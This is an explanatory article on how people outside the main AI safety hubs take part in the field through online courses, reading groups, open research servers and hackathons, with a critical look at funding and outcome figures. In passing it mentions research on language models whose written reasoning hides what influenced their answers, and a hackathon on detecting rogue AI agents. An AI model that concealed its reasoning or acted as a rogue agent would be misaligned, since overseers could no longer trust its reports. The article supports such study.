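# Remote work and geographically distributed participation in AI safety research

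## Where AI safety research is done and how people elsewhere take part

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. These harms range from AI helping criminals to humans permanently losing control of AI. Technical researchers test what a model can do, look inside its computations to explain its behaviour (interpretability) and try to train it to act as people intend (alignment). Others study the laws, company rules and international agreements that might govern AI (AI governance).

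Most people who do AI safety research for a living work in a few cities, chiefly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Others take part from a distance through online courses, mentorship over video calls, grants to individuals, reading groups and public forums. Much of the technical work can be done remotely with a computer, published papers and access to a model over the internet.

### Who employs researchers and who pays

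AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run their own safety teams, and the British government runs the AI Security Institute. Universities also have research groups, but with much smaller budgets. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts the average stipend of a computer science PhD student at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to combine a company's pace with a university's freedom. They rely mostly on donors because US federal funding agencies have limited interest in alignment research.

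Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of those donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the charitable grants platform Manifund, attributes $409 million of AI safety giving in 2025 to Coefficient, out of about $566 million from all funders with a figure for that year. The expected sums for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, but that total is rough because some money is counted twice and Coefficient's $1 billion share is its budget for catastrophic risks in general.

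Only six of the thirteen funders in Manifund's table take general applications, and they account for about $142 million, or 8%, of the 2026 total. The larger funders mostly look for grantees themselves, although Coefficient also invites applications on set themes. Funders that search for grantees will tend to find people they have already heard of, so a researcher's location could affect their chances of funding even where no rule mentions it.

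Funding also comes from a mix of sources. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and several others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft contribute alongside charities. Some companies support outsiders directly. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for safety research on models that anyone can download.

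### How many people, and where they are

In 2025, organisations devoted to AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, with about 600 working on technical research and 500 on governance, advocacy and related work. Three years earlier, the total was about 400. These estimates are based on public information and can be far off. For example, they count 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, but one of its members estimated 18.

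MATS, a selective research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, commissioned a newer headcount of the field in the spring of 2026. The contractor who did much of the work described the difficulties in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) and expected MATS to publish the results later that year. Some people, usually early donors, held leadership seats at several organisations, so a careless count would include them three or four times. Some organisations spend only part of their effort on AI. Counts also leave out contractors, including, as the writer noted, the one doing the counting.

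The headcounts also leave out a larger group, researchers who work on AI safety without belonging to an organisation that carries the label. Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted a total of 9 AI safety papers in 2019, and just two of them accepted 999 in 2026. Of the 954 with retrievable full text, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. An AI classifier sorted these papers by title and abstract, so the category's boundaries are rough, but that cannot explain so wide a gap. Most published safety research now comes from researchers outside the headcounts, many of them presumably at universities far from Berkeley.

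Five of the larger technical employers have their main offices in London or the Bay Area, and together they account for 180 of the roughly 620 technical staff in the 2025 figures. They are the UK AI Security Institute (about 50 technical staff), Anthropic (40), the model-testing nonprofit METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). This is only a rough guide to where people are, because the figures are not broken down by city and not everyone lives near their employer's main office.

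### What a hub contains

A hub is a city with enough AI safety employers, shared offices and events that researchers routinely meet in person. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a forum post arguing for new ones, says most of the field's talent is in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington D.C., with lesser centres in Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. It lists Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as cities with plenty of technical talent but no hub.

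A city can evidently produce good safety research without a shared office where people from different employers work side by side. Montreal has no such office, according to the post. By one rather generous tally, the city's AI institute, Mila, led 46 safety papers at the major conferences between 2019 and 2026, slightly more than Google DeepMind.

Constellation, a nonprofit research centre in Berkeley, shows that such an office can offer much more than desk space. It supports fellowships, including the Astra Fellowship and the fellows programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI, and helps founders set up new organisations. One of its programmes brings in senior decision-makers from outside the field to learn about risks from AI. An executive chef runs the kitchen, with the stated aim of making the building a gathering place. All this puts junior researchers in the same room as potential employers,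 co-authors and the occasional official.

Other cities have smaller versions. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, hosted fellows in both Washington and London in 2025 and tested co-working space and networking events in a new London office. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing power through hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives priority to projects whose members want to be there in person.

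*State of AI Safety 2026* (2026), an evening event held in New York by BlueDot Impact, Collider and NYCAISF, included half an hour of networking, 45 minutes of short talks and half an hour of questions. The speakers included an aide to a state legislator and two researchers presenting new papers. Someone in another country could read those papers a little later, but would find it harder to have a conversation with the aide.

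Knowing people this way saves time when choosing whom to work with. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that a stranger's application means extra checking, while someone he already knows needs only a message. This suggests a disadvantage that remote applicants have to make up for, but it doesn't prove that applicants have to live nearby, since people also get to know each other online. Transformer also warns that when funders and researchers share a handful of buildings, groupthink can be mistaken for truth.

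### Remote work, independent work and living far away

A "remote" researcher may work away from an employer's office, have no employer, or live in a place where nobody else works on AI safety. These situations cause different problems, and any of them can occur without the others.

Remote staff work away from their employer but may still work near other people in the field. In autumn 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp, which organises grant rounds for AI safety donors, advertised three remote jobs with two to four team weeks a year in the Bay Area. Someone could do one of those jobs from a shared office in London, far from the rest of the team but among others who work on AI safety.

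Independent researchers work without an employer, usually on a grant or savings, but they need not work alone. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* includes them among the people a hub should house, and an independent researcher with a desk in Berkeley may have more company than a salaried researcher in a small university department.

A remote researcher is someone who does AI safety research while living away from a hub, whether employed, grant-funded or unpaid. Because the term depends on where the person lives, a remote researcher can have an in-person job. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has a campus and colleagues on site, but he counts as remote because Montreal has no hub.

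A distributed team is a research team whose members normally work in different places. They may all live in hubs, but not all in the same one. The Astralis Foundation, a funder with twelve staff, works this way across Britain, the United States and Sweden, and research groups can do the same.

People often blame distance for problems that come from not working for a particular employer. Access to the newest AI models is the clearest case. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to study state-of-the-art systems, though some company employees report having little more access than academics do. An unaffiliated researcher who moves to San Francisco gains neighbours who work at such companies, but does not gain access to their models.

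### How the field took this shape

AI safety research began with very few offices. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and many of today's prominent researchers credit his writings with drawing them into the field. Most academics long regarded alignment as a fringe concern, so much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum of the rationalist community, and later on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Anyone online could read both forums, and a good post could earn its writer a reputation. Paid work was concentrated in a few places. In the early 2010s, researchers joined companies such as DeepMind in London. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and in 2021 Anthropic, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and Constellation all started in the Bay Area.

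Organised routes for people elsewhere came mostly after that. The Long-Term Future Fund, which dates from 2017, was an early exception; an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes it as a source of grants of $5,000 to $200,000 for individuals, independent researchers and new projects. From about 2021 online courses and mentorship programmes multiplied. BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, became the largest provider of online courses with live discussion groups, while AI Safety Camp and SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, let newcomers join a project part-time from home. Demand has far exceeded the number of places. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. In August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it was closing, and in September, according to Manifund, Coefficient's career-change grants programme moved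 to BlueDot, which now helps decide who receives the grants.

### The path of a remote researcher

People far from a hub usually start by learning the field, often through an online course or a reading group. They then produce something to show, at a hackathon or in a first project with a remote mentor. After that they need money from a grant, savings or a day job in another field. They can share finished work through forums, preprint servers and conferences, which each reach different readers. Staying informed takes effort because some of what people in hubs and AI companies know becomes public late or not at all. Working alone for long stretches brings loneliness and leaves researchers with too few people to point out mistakes, which is just as damaging to the research. Some look for a job, but according to *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, many positions require relocation or heavily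 favour it. Those who find one without moving may join a distributed team and have to learn how it writes and meets. Most people far from a hub eventually consider whether to move, visit occasionally or stay.

Success stories from the hubs are a poor guide to that choice. The people who move there often had an offer, a fellowship or a strong record already, and might have done well anywhere. Comparing them with everyone else mixes the effect of the place with the effect of who moves there. Remote researchers, and the funders and employers considering them, need to know whether distance itself reduces a researcher's output, influence or career prospects, and by how much.

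## Learning the field through an online cohort course

In 2020, people who wanted to learn about AI safety were usually told to read the AI Alignment Forum or talk to a researcher. BlueDot's co-founder Jamie Bernardi explained in *How educational courses help build fields* (2024) that both worked badly, because beginners could not tell the important posts from the half-formed ones and many were too nervous to take up an expert's time. Someone far from a hub was also less likely to meet an expert by chance.

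An online cohort course runs on fixed dates and provides a reading list, which small groups discuss live with a facilitator. Anyone with a good internet connection and about five hours a week can take part.

### The 2021 seminar

The format grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, while the regulars kept having to explain the same ideas. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, offered to write an introductory curriculum. Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, a local branch of the effective altruism movement, organised discussions around it. They tried it out on the leaders of local AI safety groups in early 2021, and that summer they took applications from anywhere in the world. Erwan expected about 50 applications and got more than 250, perhaps partly because lockdowns were keeping people at home.

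The seminar had 168 participants and 28 facilitators, most of them living outside Britain. Groups of about five met on Zoom for 90 minutes a week over seven weeks, with about two hours of reading before each meeting. Participants could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own. About 120 people attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.

In the feedback form, participants put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% on average, and recalled that it had been 57.5% before the seminar. Only 83 people answered, and they gave both figures after the seminar, so the rise depends on their memory and on who replied.

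Distance caused practical problems. The scheduling website showed participants in India only one hour of each day, so Erwan had to enter their availability by hand. Guest talks fell at awkward hours in some time zones. Groups whose members lived far apart struggled to reschedule meetings, and a few groups eventually lost all their members.

### How a course works

BlueDot, which grew out of the seminar, still uses the same basic format. Applicants apply online and explain why they want to take the course. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, described how BlueDot chose among applicants that spring. Staff ranked each one from "strong no" to "strong yes", mostly on the answers to three open questions. They usually accepted those in the top two ranks and some rated "neutral".

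BlueDot Impact runs many groups across time zones. It asks applicants when they are free each week and tries to place each person in a group that fits. In *Technical AI Safety*, its course for people who already know roughly how language models learn, each unit begins with two to three hours of reading and writing. Participants then join about eight others for a two-hour discussion on Zoom.

Chris Strahle, who facilitates groups for BlueDot Impact, described in August 2026 how he prepares for and runs a session. Two days ahead, he sends a reminder and asks who is preparing which exercise, so that participants don't all choose the same one. He also writes his own answers in advance, which makes it easier to challenge theirs. During the session he calls on people roughly in the order they raise their hands, though he sometimes lets someone who hasn't spoken go first, and he drops in on the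 breakout rooms. When someone has talked for a minute or two, he raises his virtual hand as a signal to finish.

Strahle used to let unprepared participants listen in silence. He found that this still disrupted the session and that they often turned up unprepared again, so he now asks them to move to another date. He asks the same of people with a poor connection or no camera, which is harder on participants in places with unreliable internet.

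BlueDot's alignment course used to end with a project. The project is now a separate 30-hour "sprint" with weekly mentoring, which people apply for after finishing *Technical AI Safety*. Someone who takes only the main course therefore no longer leaves with a piece of work to show.

### Formats, prices and participants

Participants can take *Technical AI Safety* part-time, at five hours a week for six weeks, or cover the same content intensively, at five hours a day for six days. The part-time version fits around a job and leaves time to think between sessions; participants in the 2021 seminar advised later participants to do the reading several days ahead. The intensive version usually means taking a week off work, but it leaves less time for people to lose interest or run into a scheduling conflict. Course length may affect attendance. When BlueDot added an extra week to its alignment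 course in June 2024, attendance at the eighth session fell from 71% to 67%, and staff suspected the extra week was the cause.

In November 2026 BlueDot Impact was taking applications for four cohort courses:

| Course | Hours | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 | Where AI is heading and what might make it go well; the recommended starting point |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 | Methods for aligning, testing and controlling AI models |
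| Frontier AI Governance | 25 | How governments can steer the development of AI |
| Biosecurity | 30 | Defence against pandemics, including AI-enabled biological attacks |

All four are free to participants, and a beginner can start with a free 90-minute course. Other organisations offer similar introductions, such as Lens Academy's six-week course built around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which its founder described in a comment on *Reflections on Lens Academy*. In Christchurch, New Zealand, students used BlueDot's materials to run an eight-week course in person. Around nine people came each week, according to *I made an AI safety fellowship*.

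BlueDot Impact says it has more than 10,000 alumni. According to its *About us* page, its first course under that name had 400 participants in 2022. It trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and began running courses monthly in 2025. Not everyone counted as trained necessarily finished a course, which matters for some of the claims below.

The clearest figures on where participants live come from AI Safety Collab, a volunteer-run programme that started in Germany and later opened to other countries. AIS Collab Germany listed 234 participants in its 2025 round. London had the most, with 32, followed by Paris (15), Berlin (12), Moscow (10) and Bengaluru (9). A few joined from Abuja, Kigali, Bishkek and Almaty. Most of the participants lived in places with few or no AI safety employers, so the format reaches the people it should suit best.

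Online cohort courses may serve some participants less well than others. In BlueDot's March 2024 course, staff identified "strong participants" based on their applications, their projects and facilitators' recommendations. Of those whose country BlueDot knew, 94% came from countries with an average income above $20,000 per person, compared with 81% of other participants. Jones suggested that differences in schooling, free time and internet quality might explain the gap, and decided against using country to select applicants. BlueDot also offered small grants for better audio equipment.

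### Drop-out and thin groups

Organisers measure completion in different ways, so the figures below are only roughly comparable. The BlueDot figures for June come from *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024). The last row covers TARA, a part-time technical course that met in person in Sydney and Melbourne and is described in *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing, 2025).

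| Course | Who stayed to the end | Who submitted a project |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual seminar, 2021 | 71% attended at least three-quarters of discussions | Not comparable (optional) |
| BlueDot alignment, March 2024 | 71% attended session 8 | 36% |
| BlueDot alignment, June 2024 | 67% attended session 8 | 50% |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 30 of 63 who came at least once (48%) | Fewer than 5 people |
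| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 38 of 60 who came at least once (63%) | 2 people |
| TARA, 2025 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 19 people (compulsory) |

The German completion rate is lower if it includes everyone who applied. In winter 2023, 118 people applied and the organisers accepted nearly all of them, but 55 never came to a session. Weekly attendance fell from about 90% to 40% by the eighth week, and about a quarter of the applicants finished. Volunteers spent nine or ten hours per successful participant, presumably much of it on groups that were losing members.

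TARA did far better over 14 weeks of full-day Saturday sessions. Its participants paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they attended at least 10 sessions and presented a project. They also met in person and worked in pairs, which makes an absence more awkward. TARA had only 21 participants, who had applied for a demanding course, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the bond, the meetings or the participants themselves. An online course could try a refundable deposit at little cost, although it could put off people for whom the sum is large.

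Professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions of BlueDot's March 2024 course, compared with 5.9 for undergraduates and 4.5 for school pupils. Jones thought that regular working hours helped, and that professionals who sign up for an online course may be more serious about it. The application ranking was much less useful for predicting attendance. Of the people ranked "strong yes", 28% missed no more than one session, compared with 30% of everyone else.

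Drop-out also affects those who stay. A group of eight can shrink to three or four by the last few weeks, which is too few for a good discussion. BlueDot then moves the remaining members to other groups, which can mean new people and a different meeting time. Participants and facilitators complained about this in June 2024, and Jones admitted that staff had given one group too little warning. People who know nobody else in the field may have joined largely for the group. Participants in that course said discussions helped them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the reading.

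### What happened to the class of 2022

BlueDot's most detailed study of careers tracked people from the alignment course that its founders ran in early 2022. The course received 450 applications, offered 342 places and cost £440 a student. Staff read the application forms and CVs and judged that 18 of the 342, about 5%, were already working on AI safety. About two years later, they searched for each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts, and sent out a survey. They concluded that 123 people were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

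Of those 105 people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot compared the 20's earlier plans with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and credited the course with their change of direction.

The whole course cost about £150,000 (342 × £440). That gives two very different prices:

- £150,000 ÷ 105 people who entered the field = about £1,400 each
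- £150,000 ÷ 20 people who would not have entered without the course = about £7,500 each

The first calculation attributes everyone's entry into the field to the course. The second counts only the course's counterfactual effect, meaning the people who would not have entered without it. BlueDot assumed that the 85 of the 105 who already wanted to work on AI safety would have entered the field anyway, which raises the price fivefold.

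The 85 may still have benefited. BlueDot believes that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them, but the value of this depends on how much time it saved and how far ahead one looks. If each of them started six months earlier, they would add about 42 years of work in total. That is small compared with the 200 years that the 20 newcomers would add if they stayed in the field for ten years. If only the next three years count, the newcomers would add 60 years, and the head start would be worth nearly as much.

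People who expect very powerful AI soon therefore care more about speed. Ryan Kidd of MATS made this argument about his own programme, saying it exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible.

### How far to trust the figure of 20

Nobody knows what the 342 people would have done without the course. The field's full-time staff nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also made AI a subject of everyday conversation. Some of the 20 could have changed their plans for either reason.

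The measurements are also imprecise. Online profiles miss people who don't publicize their work, and BlueDot's own staff decided what counted as work motivated by AI safety. BlueDot kept no reliable attendance records in 2022, so the 123 may include people who came to only one session. The study's summary credits the course with 20 careers, but the fuller account says only that "most of the 20" would otherwise be doing something else.

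The true figure could also be higher than 20, because some of the 85 who wanted to enter the field might have given up without the course. The estimate could be too high or too low, so it deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

Bernardi thought the problem had no solution. People take a course because they are already interested, he wrote, so "you'll never know the counterfactual", meaning what they would have done without it. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. But she thought the programmes could make one, because they all turn away many applicants and keep their scores and contact details. She proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups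 should be much alike, so a later difference in careers would probably come from the programme.

BlueDot is well placed to do this because its March 2024 round had a large middle group rated "neutral", only some of whom got a place. In a later spot check, staff looked up a few rejected applicants and found people who had entered AI safety or were seriously trying to, so rejection doesn't keep everyone out.

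One objection to the design is that funders would learn only about borderline applicants. The study would miss outstanding applicants, a few of whom may do most of the good, because they always get in. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without a course, so a course may make less difference to them. No one has tested which effect is larger.

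Even if a course clearly helped someone get a job, the field has gained nothing from that hire if the employer would otherwise have hired an equally good person. This could matter a good deal for junior research posts, which attract many applicants. It matters less when someone starts a new organisation or fills a job that had stood empty.

### The 25% claim and the money behind it

BlueDot now says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, BlueDot does not define an impactful role or explain how it arrived at the figure. A permanent research job would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether BlueDot counts three-month fellowships, part-time contracts, jobs in biosecurity or new posts for people who already worked in AI policy.

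The 25% figure is also hard to reconcile with other numbers from BlueDot. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people. But *Technical AI Safety* advertises only "100s now working on making AI go well", and in an October 2026 podcast from BlueDot Impact, Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people in total work on the problem full-time. The 25% might apply only to recent courses, to people who finished or to those who answered a survey. "Impactful roles" might also cover much more than AI safety. The figure therefore doesn't show that a prospective student has a one-in-four chance of a research job.

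Even if accurate, the claim covers only graduates. If two-thirds of participants finish, as in June 2024, then 25% of graduates is about 17% of those who started. Neither figure accounts for people who would have found such a role without the course.

Funders have nevertheless increased their support. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support (2024)* (2024) describes a two-year grant of about $5 million. In June 2025 the foundation Good Ventures awarded BlueDot $25,649,888 on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures lists this as general support over three years, so BlueDot can spend it on more than courses.

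At the exchange rate of the earlier grant, $25.6 million is about £20 million. If each additional person still cost £7,500, it would have to bring in more than 2,600 people who would otherwise have stayed away. Erwan thinks the whole field employs about that many, so this seems unlikely within three years. The funder probably expects to pay more per person than in 2022, or values other results, such as faster careers and better-informed officials.

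### After the course

Many graduates finish with a good overview of AI safety but no obvious next step. A 30-hour course is too short to teach someone to do research, and the full-time fellowships that teach this are selective. Course graduates with no research experience also face growing competition for jobs, including from people who have completed those fellowships. Thomas-Walters cited an estimate by Weronika Żurek that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026.

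TARA's organisers aimed to fill this gap with practical training, at a cost of about 900 Australian dollars a person. By the time of their report, one of the 19 people who finished had an offer from a research programme and three had part-time AI safety roles. The organisers wrote that they should have given participants more support and introductions after the course.

BlueDot staff now look for promising participants during the course and introduce them to employers and fellowship organisers. Graduates can also apply for small grants, the project sprint or an in-person programme such as Context Week. Some of this help requires travel, and BlueDot moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026. The project sprint is the most useful of these options for graduates who cannot travel, because it produces work that an employer or mentor can judge from anywhere.

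A short project is hard to do well. In the June 2024 course, half of the participants submitted a project and judges rated 56% of those as high quality, so 28% of the class produced high-quality work. That share was nearly double the one in March, after BlueDot had added templates, weekly goals and more peer feedback. Some participants still found 20 hours too little for a substantial project, and participants often ran into technical problems and wanted more help with them.

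## Joining reading groups, open research servers and hackathons

People who did not get a place on a course, or who finished one without an obvious next step, can join a reading group, a public research server or a weekend hackathon, none of which has an admissions round. The evidence that these routes help people into research is weak. Reading groups publish almost nothing about what their members go on to do, and the evidence for servers and hackathons is mostly success stories and totals that the organisers compile themselves.

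### Virtual reading groups

A reading group meets online, usually once a week, to discuss a paper. The AISafety.com Reading Group has held more than 300 sessions. *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328* describes the usual format: members chat and introduce themselves, the host summarises the paper for about half an hour, and everyone then discusses it and chooses the next one. Members need to do little, but the host has to prepare a talk nearly every week. According to an older listing, *AISafety.com Reading Group*, he also posts the summaries on YouTube for people who cannot attend.

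The AI Safety Reading Group sometimes invites researchers to discuss their own work, so members far from a hub can question them directly. According to a notice for the group, early guests, when it still met on Skype, included the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah.

Members of the *AI Safety Evals Reading Group* suggest papers on evals, which are tests of what AI models can do or tend to do, and volunteer to present them. Andreas Turanski hosts the group, and BlueDot sponsors it. The group logged 61 sessions between April 2025 and early August 2026, and in 15 of them the presenter had written the paper or critique under discussion. A later schedule, *BlueDot Evals Reading Group*, lists another author to present on 27 October 2026.

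One regular, Morgan Sinclaire, began presenting other people's papers in May 2025 and presented his or her own in April 2026. Sinclaire might have written it without the group, but presenting gives members practice at explaining research to people who ask hard questions.

A group's meeting time limits who can attend live. The AISafety.com group meets on Thursdays at 20:45 Central European Time, which in winter is late morning in San Francisco but 1:15 on Friday morning in India. AI-Plans' *Weekly AI Alignment Paper Reading Groups*, a ten-week series on Discord, met on Fridays at 15:00 UTC. That time suits India (20:30) and Nigeria (16:00) much better, although it is 7:00 in California in winter. Recordings help people who can't attend, though viewers can't ask questions or get to know the other members. The evals group has recorded nearly every session since late January 2026.

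Groups also have to decide what to do about people who haven't read the paper. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Club* opens its sessions with a short summary for them. This makes it easier to attend after a long day at work, though someone who always relies on the summary will not learn to read papers.

None of these groups publishes attendance figures. AI-Plans showed 52 people registered, but that number covers several parallel groups and doesn't show how many attended in week ten.

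### A twelve-week group, worked through

People who want to know whether a language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), shows how it reached its answer can use the evals group's schedule as a reading list. The group has covered at least eight papers on this question, including *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and the more optimistic *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

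In week 1, the group members introduce themselves and divide up the papers. Eight members each present one paper in weeks 2 to 9. Everyone works on a small experiment in weeks 10 and 11, and they compare results in week 12. The hours below are estimates for a member who presents once.

| Activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reading eight papers, two hours each | 16 |
| Twelve meetings of 90 minutes | 18 |
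| Preparing one presentation | 4 |
| Experiment and a one-page write-up | 10 |
| Total | 48 |

That is four hours a week. The organiser should allow another hour for reminders and for replacing presenters who drop out.

For the experiment, members could give a small downloadable model twenty multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. They would then count how often the hint changes the model's answer and how often it appears in the model's reasoning. Twenty questions are too few for a publishable result, but enough to show where such tests go wrong.

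By the end of the reading group, a member should be able to explain what each paper measured and what the comparison was. They should also be able to name a weakness in one of the papers, suggest a test that would expose it, and run a small version of an experiment. They will probably not be ready to choose and lead a research project alone.

A failing reading group usually shows signs of trouble before people stop coming. By week 4, perhaps only two or three members have read the paper, so the presenter's summary takes up the whole session. The same two people do most of the talking. Nobody volunteers to present, and the organiser fills the empty slots.

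If attendance falls as far as it did in the German course described earlier, a group of twelve will have about five people left by week 8. If fewer than four people come two weeks running, the organiser should ask the absentees why, then change the time, choose shorter papers or merge with another group. Ending the group early is also reasonable.

### EleutherAI and the open research server

Some online communities do research as well as read it. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat platform. Its founders wanted to make a public version of GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had not released. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022).

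Anyone could join the server and read almost every discussion. A project usually started when one member tried an idea and posted the results. If others were interested, that member recruited volunteers, asked to use the group's shared computers and perhaps opened a channel for the project. People who dropped in could read the whole history, offer to fix something and become co-authors.

Laurence Golding, a web developer, found EleutherAI through a Reddit post and spent the next month collecting and processing text. He became the fourth of twelve authors on the paper about the Pile, an 800-gigabyte dataset for training language models. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, at first read along without taking part. He recalled in a retrospective by EleutherAI (2021) that he later helped with the early development of GPT-NeoX, the group's software for training large models, wrote papers and maintained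 a website. Both co-authored the paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest publicly available English language model when it came out in February 2022.

EleutherAI's volunteers could not have paid for the computing power themselves. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, already had free access to Google's AI chips through a research programme. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to supply graphics processors for free. In return, EleutherAI promised to thank the company publicly, publish the model for anyone to use, and make a smaller version that would be easier to run. A global chip shortage then delayed the work for months.

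Because the work was public, others could see who was good at it. Shivanshu Purohit, who first followed the server from a distance, said friends there helped him find his first stable job. He later became one of the three people running EleutherAI. OpenAI hired Ben Wang and Leo Gao, and Stability AI recruited most of the members with experience in image-generating models.

These are the people who stayed and did well. EleutherAI has not published a count of those who joined, offered to help and then stopped taking part, although Phang and colleagues say that volunteers often lost interest or delivered work late. They also warn that outsiders could take an idea from the public channels and publish it first. That would do more harm to a newcomer whose only credential would be the paper.

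EleutherAI's volunteer model nearly collapsed in 2022. Leaders left for paid jobs or started their own organisations, and the remaining members followed the activity elsewhere. EleutherAI later explained that it had been teaching people well-paid skills and then asking them to work for free. Most contributors also couldn't sustain doing research on top of a forty-hour job. EleutherAI became a nonprofit in early 2023 and announced that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time.

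EleutherAI's server is still open, but newcomers now have a smaller role in it. The organization has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and it asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to observe. Its community has more than 200 active members a month and spans over 30 countries, according to EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community*. Beginners can still learn a lot by watching researchers argue over a failed experiment. Becoming a co-author probably takes more skill on arrival than it did in 2020, when hardly anyone had trained a large model in public.

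People with little research experience can also apply to EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, a five-week online programme of mentored projects. In 2026 it asked for between 6 and 30 hours a week. EleutherAI reports that in 2025, the programme's first year, more than 500 people applied, 142 got a place and 99 were still active at the end. At least four workshop papers followed, including one about continuing piano music and another about compressing audio, so people who want to work on safety will need to choose their project carefully.

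### Weekend hackathons

In a research hackathon, teams spend a weekend producing a short piece of research. Apart Research, a nonprofit that works mostly remotely, has run more than 50 hackathons, which it calls sprints. Participants can join online, and many sprints also have local sites where teams work together. The sign-up form for Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) offers "no prior experience" as an answer.

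Each sprint has a theme and several tracks. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), which runs online from 11 to 13 December, is about distinguishing rogue AI agents from agents that a person is steering. Teams can collect real examples, simulate agents or work on detection methods. They must submit a summary and a report by the deadline, and can add code, slides or a recorded talk.

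Judges then score the reports and write comments. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging a September sprint with 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Apart told judges to allow twenty to thirty minutes per report, including written feedback. Schipper read seven in one evening, and a script he used to check his consistency showed that his standard had slipped by three-quarters of a level. A team's score is therefore a rough guide, and the comments may be more useful.

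According to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, Apart invites some teams with the best entries to spend about two weeks turning their reports into polished blog posts, which also serve as applications to its Studio. The Studio lasts four to six weeks and ends with a research proposal. The strongest teams then get four to six months of support in a part-time fellowship to turn the proposal into a conference paper. By December 2026 Apart's list of programmes no longer named the Studio separately, so that stage may have changed.

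In November 2025 Apart Research gave the following totals:

- more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons
- 485 research reports
- 45 hackathon participants supported in the Studio since December 2024
- 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed publications
- 30 placements at more than 20 organisations

Even if all 30 placements began with a hackathon, that is about 6 for every 1,000 participants. Many people attend out of curiosity and never look for a job in the field, so this figure understates the chances of someone who is serious about finding one. But Apart seeks out experienced scientists and engineers, and some of the 30 would have found such jobs anyway. Like BlueDot, Apart has published no comparison showing how many.

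The individual cases are more persuasive, though unrepresentative. According to Apart, Sami Jawhar joined METR's technical staff largely because of a hackathon project. Cameron Tice took part in a hackathon and later founded Geodesic Research, a safety research organisation. Philip Quirke, an IT professional who started with no AI experience, became a research lead at the AI company Martian.

Apart Research's *About* page lists newer and much larger totals of more than 8,700 participants, 1,700 projects and 60 publications, but it does not update the number of placements. Apart does not describe all 60 publications as peer-reviewed, so that total cannot replace the earlier count of 22 peer-reviewed publications.

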